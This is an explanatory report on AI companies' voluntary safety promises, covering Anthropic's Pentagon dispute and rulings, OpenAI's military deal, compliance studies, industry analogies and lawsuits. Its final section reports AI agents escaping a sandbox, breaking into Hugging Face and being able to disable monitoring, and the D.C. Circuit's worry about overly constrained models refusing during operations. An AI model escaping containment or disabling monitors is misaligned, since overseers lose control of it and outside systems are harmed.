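Hegseth's order would have done the most damage. Taken literally, it would have forced a company that sewed army uniforms to give up either its army work or Claude, even if it used Claude only to answer customers' emails. Anthropic estimated that if all the measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers connected to the Pentagon, and "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic to express fear or confusion. One partner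 with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched its Food and Drug Administration work to a competitor's model.

### The arguments over who sets the limits

In emails to Michael, Amodei gave practical reasons for the two limits. He wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that mistakes could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that "existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He presented both points as based on knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and said he was not questioning the Pentagon's judgement about military operations.

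The surveillance argument explains why "any lawful use" did not satisfy Anthropic. Suppose an agency buys the location records of a million phones from a data broker, which it can often do without a warrant. A few analysts could not examine that many records, but a model could identify everyone who attended a series of protests and list their workplaces and friends. If no law forbids the purchase or the analysis, an "any lawful use" term permits this use of the model, but Anthropic's limit would have prohibited it.

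The government's main argument was about authority. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and Trump wrote that the company wanted the military to obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later made the argument more calmly in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, writing that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". The argument has force because voters can't remove Amodei as they can a president.

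Michael also raised a more practical objection. He stated in a sworn declaration that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. No commander would want to depend on such a call during an attack. Thayer (2026) similarly argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses of technology that a mission depends on.

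These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but much weaker reasons for declaring Anthropic a security risk. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the appeals court that if the model didn't meet the government's needs, it could simply not buy the model, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

Pentagon officials said they wanted neither mass domestic surveillance nor fully autonomous weapons. If so, Anthropic's limits would have restricted little of what they wanted to do in the short term, and the two sides were mainly arguing about the future. The uses permitted under an "any lawful use" term change whenever Congress, the courts or the executive change the law. A limit written into the contract stays in force until both sides agree to remove it.

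### The California judgment

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because only the D.C. Circuit can review exclusions under the 2018 law. In San Francisco, Lin temporarily blocked the other measures on 26 March and issued a final judgment on 27 August. She ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, had given it no proper chance to respond, and had misused section 3252.

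Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this to mean covert acts, such as hiding malicious code in a product. Anthropic had openly asked for particular contract terms, and she held that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by insisting on them.

Most of the government's factual case had also failed. The designation was based on a memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it could not reach a deployed model, and the government did not answer it. The government argued instead that any opaque AI model could contain hidden flaws and that it no longer trusted Anthropic to keep its models free of them. It also conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's order to contractors.

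Lin pointed to several events that were hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage. Three days before the ban, Hegseth had threatened to use a law meant for essential suppliers. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to deploy it.

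The government replied that it would have taken the same steps if Anthropic had refused in private, but Lin rejected this. The Pentagon had accepted the two limits for about two years, while giving Anthropic high security clearances and praising its work. The court record showed no mention of a supply chain risk before the dispute became public, and Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason its risk level had risen.

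Lin ruled for Anthropic in part but rejected its claim that the president had violated the separation of powers. She also emphasised that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes. Her judgment protected Anthropic from punishment for its public statements but gave it no right to sell Claude to the military on its own terms.

### The D.C. Circuit's decision

The D.C. Circuit had already refused in April to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. It weighed the financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", as quoted in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

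Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, relied on the wider wording of the 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to deny or disrupt its function. Katsas held that this definition depends on what Anthropic does and requires no bad motive, though he accepted that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour "with noble intentions".

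Anthropic repeated that it could not switch off a deployed model. Katsas answered that Anthropic trains each new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old models forever. This argument is stronger than the one in Michael's memo because a military that relies on Claude will want the next model, and Anthropic could train that model to refuse more. The Pentagon would test it first, but might have to choose between a model it disliked and an outdated one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority found the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations "deeply sobering".

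The majority also found no retaliation, concluding that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. The court held that any failure to give advance notice did no lasting harm, because Anthropic later received the evidence and unsuccessfully asked the Pentagon to reconsider.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" covers only deceptive and subversive acts, because it appears in a list with verbs such as "sabotage", and that Congress did not mean the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions on its product. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, called the ruling troubling in *D.C. Circuit’s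 Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

### Why both rulings can stand

| | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | These and, in the majority's view, open changes to how a product works |
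| Other measures reviewed | Trump's and Hegseth's orders of 27 February | None |
| Why the government acted | Mainly to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

The two courts reviewed different decisions under different definitions. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. It is therefore consistent to hold that Anthropic is not an adversary under section 3252 but that Claude poses a risk under the 2018 law. Lin also had to consider two sweeping orders full of insults about the company's politics, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only a procurement decision.

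Lin and the D.C. Circuit are harder to reconcile on the government's motive. If Lin is right, the government imposes the heavy penalties for arguing in public, and a company that refuses quietly may lose only the contract. If the D.C. Circuit is right, the refusal alone is enough for an exclusion. Any developer deciding whether to keep a limit in its military terms would want to know which is right.

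On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A group of Catholic theologians supported the request, as did former security officials including Leon Panetta, who had been CIA director and defence secretary (Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). Morse expected the court to agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed panels that sided with the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

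The court does not appear to have decided by the start of December. The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude remains in force, but other federal agencies may use Anthropic's products, and military contractors may use them for unrelated work. Some contractors may be more cautious. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reported that, after the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using the products entirely. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported in August that the government was expected to appeal Lin's judgment.

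### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its agreement for classified work on the night of 27 February. Altman had said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines, and the company listed three of its own: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. It then published part of the contract, which let the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes and expressed the limits mostly by reference to existing law.

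| | Anthropic's limits | OpenAI's published terms, February 2026 | After the March amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans, even if lawful | Use must comply with existing law on surveillance and privacy | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of such weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | The same |
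| Means of enforcement | Contract only | Contract, plus safeguards that OpenAI runs | The same |

The original terms added little to what the law already required. Pentagon policy calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but it does not ban autonomous weapons. A weapon that satisfied the policy would therefore have satisfied the contract. OpenAI argued that the contract's limits would survive if the government later relaxed its laws and policies, because the contract referred to those in force at the time. That protection would add meaningfully to existing law, but a court might have to decide whether the contract provides it, since it also permits all lawful purposes.

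OpenAI amended the agreement within days, after criticism from the public and its own staff. Altman admitted that the announcement was rushed and looked opportunistic. The new wording covered personal data that agencies buy commercially, so it would forbid the analysis of protesters' phone records described above. It also excluded intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency unless the parties made a new agreement. The amendment clearly went beyond existing law, although its use of the word "intentional" leaves room for surveillance that an agency describes as incidental. It did not strengthen the limit on weapons.

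OpenAI also said it would run its models in the cloud with its own safety systems and involve staff with security clearances. In a leaked memo to Anthropic's employees, which Lin's order quotes, Amodei called these safety systems "safety theater" and much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying "straight up lies". He was writing about a rival on the day the government banned his company, so the memo is not neutral evidence. Anthropic's limits had no technical enforcement, and a filter that OpenAI controls could in principle enforce limits better.

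A filter checks one request at a time. If an analyst asks a model to match two lists of names, the filter may be unable to distinguish a payroll from a surveillance programme. OpenAI would have to rely on its staff with security clearances to know the purpose, and it has not said how much they can see. Unlike Google, though, OpenAI kept control of its safety mechanisms.

A group of OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned in early March, saying that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation had deserved more deliberation. The protests may have helped bring about the amendment, but OpenAI kept the contract.

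The episode therefore constrained OpenAI only partly. The company took the Pentagon's business, and within a week it had obtained a limit on purchased data that was missing from its first published terms. The Pentagon agreed to that limit days after banning Anthropic for insisting on a similar one. It may have objected less to the limit itself than to how Anthropic had argued for it, as Lin's findings suggest, or it may have been unwilling to lose a second supplier in the same week.

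### Anthropic's policy and its leaders' convictions

Anthropic's refusal is the clearest case so far of a developer giving up business it wanted to keep a limit. The company already had the contract, which shows that it wanted the work. OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted "any lawful use" terms, which shows that a similar company could take the work. Amodei also gave the reasons for the limits in private emails, weeks before the ban and before anyone sued.

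It is less clear that the written policy held Anthropic back. Anthropic could change its military terms whenever it liked, and it had done so repeatedly. It had allowed offensive cyber operations, and during the talks it offered to remove most of the remaining restrictions. If Michael's account of the December meeting is right, it was even willing to consider exceptions to the last two. In the same month as the refusal, it dropped a commitment in its safety framework to pause development unilaterally. Anthropic would not have treated so many of its published commitments as negotiable if it had felt bound by them.

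The convictions of Amodei and his colleagues best explain which clauses they chose to keep. Amodei had been writing about AI-enabled repression and autonomous weapons for some time. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, stated in the lawsuit that dropping the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". He said this after the event and in Anthropic's interest, but it is consistent with the earlier emails.

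The simple model in the first section, in which a company weighs only money, does not predict the refusal well. At first Anthropic stood to lose an agreement worth at most $200 million. Hegseth's threat of 24 February raised the potential loss to billions of dollars, and Amodei still refused two days later. He may not have believed the threat, or he may have feared that Anthropic would lose its reputation for safety and some of its staff if it gave in. Michael accused the company of using the negotiations for public relations, but the alarm among its business customers suggests that the publicity cost it money, at least at first.

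The policy still had some influence. The two limits had been in the military terms since 2024, so Anthropic was defending an arrangement that the Pentagon had already accepted. Lin relied on this when she rejected the government's account of its motives. A new demand during the talks would have been much easier to portray as obstruction. The limits were also specific enough to make clear what giving them up would mean. By contrast, Lin's account of the negotiations does not mention Anthropic's duty as a public benefit corporation or the trust that elects part of its board. The legal form may have made Anthropic's directors less afraid of angry investors, but there is no direct evidence that it affected the decision.

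Anthropic lost its Pentagon contracts and has spent most of a year in court. Its other losses were smaller than it had feared, largely because Judge Lin blocked the wider measures within a month. The government cited reports of the company's revenue growth in April and June to argue that the label had not harmed it. Anthropic went public in November and raised about 400 times the maximum value of the Pentagon agreement. These outcomes don't show that refusing was safe in February. A smaller company, or one that drew a different judge, might not have survived the same treatment.

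Anthropic's refusal did not keep AI out of the uses the company objected to, because the Pentagon could turn to suppliers with weaker limits. It did draw public attention to the gap between what the law forbids and what people expect it to forbid, and OpenAI's amendment narrowed part of that gap. But Hegseth's order still applies to every new contract. Unless the full D.C. Circuit overturns the September ruling, the next developer to refuse will know that the government can lawfully exclude it from the military's supply chain.

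## 2023–2026: Studies that score companies on their promises

Several research groups have scored many companies against promises they all made. These studies cover more companies than the disputes over military contracts, which involved only a few and became public because they were exceptional. The scores mostly measure what companies disclose. Stronger tests of whether voluntary promises change conduct come from older industries, especially chemicals, where American factories had to report their pollution to the government whether or not their owners had promised to reduce it.

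### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated images and sound, publish reports on their models, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. The White House set no penalties and created no way to check whether they kept their promises.

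Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. They counted only information the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed in 76% of cases, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13%.

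The companies did worst on protecting model weights, which a thief could use to run a stolen model without any of the developer's safeguards. The commitment yielded three indicators:

| What the companies promised | What earned the point | Developers that earned it |
|---|---|---|
| Store the weights securely | Controls that specifically protect weights, not just good general cybersecurity | Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
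| Detect threats from insiders | A detection programme that covers the company's models or AI services | Anthropic |
| Limit access to staff who need it | Limits on access to the weights themselves, not just to data or code | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |

Anthropic scored two out of three, or 67%, because its security policy described tools for managing access but did not specifically say that they restricted access to weights. Anthropic may well have restricted that access, but the researchers could only score what it had written.

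The study's headline average for this commitment is 17%, with 11 of the 16 companies at zero. Its detailed tables give 23%, with ten at zero. The difference comes from Palantir, which received full marks by default in the tables because it does not develop frontier models. Such defaults matter even more for the commitment on marking AI-generated content, where the average was 92%. Half of the companies received full marks because they made no models that produce images or sound.

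A company that scored zero may still have good security. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies have good reasons to keep some security practices secret, though they point out that at least one company disclosed something on each indicator. Meta scored zero partly because the study assessed Llama 3.3, whose weights Meta had released to the public, so there was little reason to guard them.

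Scores can also be too generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child safety organisations, although encryption on its messaging platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave credit for a helpful step even if the company contradicted it elsewhere, because the White House had not defined what "protecting children" required.

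### Why disclosure scores do not measure constraint

Suppose one company has had a programme to detect insider threats since 2021 and describes it on its website. Another sets one up because it signed the White House commitments, but keeps it confidential. Only the first company scores the point, although the promise changed only the second company's conduct.

Something similar probably happened with public reporting. All 16 companies earned the point for describing their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since companies have to tell customers what a model can do in order to sell it. The automated part of their search also covered actions from the start of 2023, so a company could earn credit for something it did before signing, up to 18 months before in Apple's case.

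The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. The researchers think the more likely explanation is that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. The first group also had more time to act, but both groups had at least 15 months before the cut-off. If the researchers are right, the scores are better evidence of which companies were willing to sign early than of what signing did.

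To estimate the commitments' effect, researchers would have to score the same companies before they signed and compare them with similar companies that never signed. The comparison would be difficult because nearly all the leading American developers signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require companies to report what they did, partly to clarify whether the promise changed their conduct.

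### Indexes of transparency and safety

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers compile each year, scores developers on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) includes indicators for whether a developer discloses which behaviours it permits, restricts and prohibits in its models, and whether outsiders have a clear process for reporting flaws. It also includes indicators for disclosing the model's five largest business users and five largest government contracts. Those disclosures would help outsiders look for exemptions by showing which customers had enough bargaining power to get one. A list of contracts would not reveal their terms, however, and a developer could earn full marks for publishing its prohibitions while waiving them for its largest customer.

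The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on conduct as well as disclosure. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas, including current harms, safety frameworks and governance. Five of the companies also answered a survey. Seven outside experts graded each company in each area, deciding for themselves how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

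| Company | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

In the first edition, in 2024, Anthropic received a C and the other five companies a D+ or lower, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that quotes the magazine IEEE Spectrum. The leading companies' grades therefore rose between 2024 and 2025 and then stopped rising. The latest changes in grades are weak evidence of changes in conduct. OpenAI missed a C+, which starts at 2.3, by 0.02, and xAI missed a D- by 0.05. The July edition also added two indicators, on military use and on serious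 incidents, which could have changed grades even if conduct stayed the same.

The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development on their own if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have also said they support the option of a general pause, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries stop at the same time on terms everyone can verify. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the institute's index as evidence that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

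Four companies loosened their pledge to pause as their models grew more capable, which is better evidence about whether promises constrain companies than the grades are. A pledge to pause has little effect on a company while its models are far from the threshold, but a large one once they are close. The four companies acted as one would expect if the pledge had begun to threaten their business. They may also sincerely believe that a careful company should not pause alone while less careful ones continue, but they could have made the same argument when they made the promise.

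The index is less precise about military work. It lists Anthropic and Google DeepMind among companies that once banned military applications, but Google's 2018 principles always allowed military customers, and Anthropic's policy banned particular uses, such as weapons work. Reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that reportedly killed about 120 children. Dario Amodei said he did not know how the military had used Anthropic's system, but that the use did not violate the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

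A company can therefore keep its own rule and still lose marks because the reviewers think the rule permits too much. That is reasonable in a safety index, but it means the grades do not measure whether companies keep their promises. Other indicators have even less to do with those promises, such as whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence and whether it answered the institute's own survey.

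### Promises to publish safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to adopt safety frameworks for their most advanced models, and four more joined later. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025), from the AI evaluation group METR, found that 12 companies had, including ten of the original 16. The six original signatories without a published framework were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu (now Z.ai), which still had not published one in June 2026.

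Several companies had started publishing frameworks in September 2023, before the summit, so they did not need the promise to do it. At least two others published theirs in February 2025, in the week the deadline expired, so the promise probably influenced when they published, and perhaps whether they did.

That same month The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the 16 signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. Under this strict standard, a company fails if its detailed framework omits one required element, just as it would if it had published nothing.

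No one appears to have published a count of how many changes to AI companies' policies have loosened rules and how many have tightened them. A simple count would mislead anyway. Google DeepMind, for example, extended its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and models it uses internally, but weakened its commitment to pause. That would count as three changes that tightened rules and one that loosened them, even though the pause could have cost Google more than the other three combined.

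### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Five years later, the industry's main American trade association created Responsible Care, a set of ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices, which every member had to adopt. Under the codes, companies had to reduce waste and pollution, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. The association could expel members who persistently ignored the programme, but it had never expelled one when King and Lenox studied the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* in 2000.

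King and Lenox had data that nobody has for AI. Since 1987, American factories above a certain size had been obliged to report how much they released of more than 200 toxic chemicals. The two researchers matched these reports to 3,606 factories owned by about 1,500 companies, of which 130 belonged to the programme in 1990. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and then estimated how much a factory of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit:

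relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions predicted from the factory's size and branch.

If factories with 200 workers in one branch of industry typically emitted 50 units and one of them emitted 70, that factory was 20 units dirtier than expected. King and Lenox standardised these differences and averaged them for each company, so they could compare a large paint maker with a small producer of industrial gases.

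Companies that joined the programme were dirtier than others in the same branches of the industry. After 1990, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, and its progress sped up after the programme began, but members improved no faster than they had before. A company could have cited members' falling emissions to present the programme as a success, and only the comparison with non-members showed otherwise.

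The evidence that members did worse than non-members is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox compared each company with its own record, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left after 1990. Members might also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier. The programme may have helped indirectly, by drawing public attention to the companies that stayed out.

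Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed a more basic objection, that dirtier companies chose to join and would have improved slowly anyway. They predicted whether a factory's owner would join from the characteristics of the owner's other factories, which should not directly affect pollution at that factory. Using data on 3,278 factories from 1988 to 2001, they found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable factories. Membership may have protected companies from outside pressure, as King and Lenox had suggested.

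Both studies cover the programme before it required outside certification. In 2002 an industry representative replied that the association had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification (Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). King's research directly helped improve the programme, according to a federal report cited in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* King concluded that effective programmes usually combine impartial checks with pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation.

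The American nuclear industry's safety institute inspected power stations and twice passed its assessments to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox add that nuclear companies were few and faced less competition than chemical makers.

There are also few leading AI developers, so they can watch one another closely, but they compete fiercely. Their safety frameworks resemble the early Responsible Care codes in that each developer sets its own thresholds and mostly judges for itself whether it has met them. The Future of Life Institute complains that the frameworks sometimes lack measurable thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. Legislatures can supply the missing sanctions, as California has begun to do, although critics already allege breaches of its law.

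The chemical evidence applies best to joint pledges, such as those made to the White House and in Seoul, because a careless company can sign them and share the reputation of more careful signatories. It applies less well to a usage policy that one company writes for itself, because other companies' good conduct doesn't improve that company's image. AI developers' promises are also harder to test than chemical companies' promises. Factories release measurable pollution every year, but a framework meant to prevent a rare catastrophe could fail without visible signs until the catastrophe happened.

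### The Business Roundtable's stakeholder statement

In August 2019 the chief executives of 181 large American companies signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, their lobbying group, promising to deliver value to employees, customers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. Like Google's AI Principles, the statement had no legal force. In *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022) examined more than 600 documents from the 128 American public companies that had signed, looking for signs in the two years after the statement that the companies intended to change anything.

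They found almost none. Most of the companies updated their governance guidelines in that time, and most of those kept an explicit commitment to putting shareholders first. Directors' pay still depended on the share price, and no company tied it to the treatment of workers or communities. Shareholders at 26 companies submitted proposals on how to carry out the statement. All 26 companies opposed them, and most replied that signing had not required any changes. Bebchuk and Tallarita concluded that the statement was mostly for show.

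The Business Roundtable says that the best chief executives had long run their companies this way and signed the statement partly to describe what they already did. This explanation answers the accusation of hypocrisy, but if it is true, the statement did little to constrain those companies. A better objection is that governance documents do not show how a company treats its workers, and that treatment could improve without any change to the bylaws.

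Dammann and Lawrence (2024), in *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, looked at conduct instead. Companies that signed in 2019 were slightly more likely than others to leave Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. They also had better ratings for how they treated employees and communities, and these ratings later improved further. Dammann and Lawrence argue that signing is a useful signal because a chief executive who expects to break the promise risks more embarrassment than one who means to keep it. They acknowledge that experts dispute what such ratings measure, and that Raghunandan and Rajgopal found that signatories committed more environmental and labour violations than other companies.

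Even if Dammann and Lawrence are right, a promise can predict good conduct without causing it. They argue that the statement was meant only to inform investors about the people running the company, not to create new obligations. Early signatures on the White House commitments may have worked the same way. A customer choosing between AI suppliers could reasonably prefer a company that makes detailed promises, because careful companies may be more willing to make them, but those promises may not hold once the company's leaders or incentives change.

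Bebchuk and Tallarita's method is easier to apply to AI than King and Lenox's, because it needs only documents. It involves checking whether a company that makes a public promise also writes it into the rules that govern its directors and their pay. OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause would fail this test, because it is in the OpenAI Charter but not in the certificate of incorporation. The rule that OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission in safety and security decisions would pass, but OpenAI adopted it under an agreement with two attorneys general.

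## 2025–2026: Laws and lawsuits that enforce published promises

Published principles and safety frameworks have no legal force by themselves, but a company can be taken to court over what it wrote in them. Regulators can use consumer protection laws, which long predate the AI industry, to accuse it of deceiving the public. Since January 2026, California has also been able to penalise a large developer for failing to follow its own safety framework, even if nobody was misled. As of the start of December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether a leading AI developer broke either kind of law over its safety promises, so the accusations described here remain unproven.

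### What deception law requires

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices. Under a policy it adopted in 1983, it must show that a company's statement or omission was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, and that it was material, meaning likely to affect a decision such as whether to buy. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

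California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To prove that a practice is fraudulent, the state's attorney general must show that it was likely to deceive members of the public, but need not identify anyone who was deceived. The penalty is up to $2,500 per violation. California courts have sometimes counted each person who received a misleading statement as a separate violation, so a statement that reached 400 people could lead to a penalty of up to $1 million.

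Both laws are easier to use against a precise promise. In 2020 the FTC accused the video-call company Zoom of advertising end-to-end encryption while keeping keys that could have let it access customers' meetings. An engineer could check Zoom's encryption claim. If Zoom had written only that it cared deeply about security, the FTC would have had a much weaker case, because courts treat such vague claims as puffery that no reasonable customer relies on.

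Zoom settled without paying a fine because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception. The FTC usually obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating a 2012 order on privacy. A company's voluntary statement can therefore lead to an order that binds it for many years.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a compliance document from May 2026, contains promises of very different precision.

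| OpenAI's wording | Evidence that would show it to be false |
|---|---|
| "We build for safety at every step" | Hard to think of any |
| "We may solicit and obtain input from external experts" | None, because OpenAI may also choose not to |
| "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default" | Records of models running with open internet access as the normal setting |
| It will publish material changes within 30 days | A material change that it published later or not at all |

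Even in its statement about sandboxes, which are isolated test environments, OpenAI claimed only to have a control, not that the control always works. The statement could still be true if a model broke out of a properly restricted sandbox. A regulator would have a stronger case with a claim about how well the sandbox worked, or evidence that OpenAI knew the sandbox was failing while it continued to reassure people.

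### California's complaint and the FTC's inquiry

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that the company misled its customers and the public about its precautions. The California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI promised robust monitoring, and research environments secure enough to stop its models from causing damage outside them. According to the complaint, OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate.

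California says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, also cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the company could disable its monitoring. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has separately acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' reasoning did not run on the evaluations involved in the July incident. This admission could be strong evidence if OpenAI had told the public that such monitors always ran, but much weaker if it had only called monitoring important.

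OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since July. Other companies' failures would not make a false statement true, although OpenAI could argue that informed readers already knew such controls were imperfect. These improvements may affect what a judge orders, but they do not rebut the claim about OpenAI's earlier statements.

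California may also have to explain why the statements mattered to customers. A business deciding whether to give OpenAI's agents access to its computers would care how well OpenAI controls those agents, but someone who uses ChatGPT to plan meals may never have thought about how the company tests unreleased models. The state's other main claim, that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance, avoids this difficulty because it concerns danger to the public and would not require a broken promise.

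California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state is also seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible. It accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

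Florida had already sued OpenAI and Altman in June under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* (2026). That complaint is about ChatGPT's effects on users, including self-harm and violence, and the Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI falsely assured users it was safe. The two states are using similar laws to challenge very different kinds of safety claim.

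In October, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, and it reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It has not accused either company of anything. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reported that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

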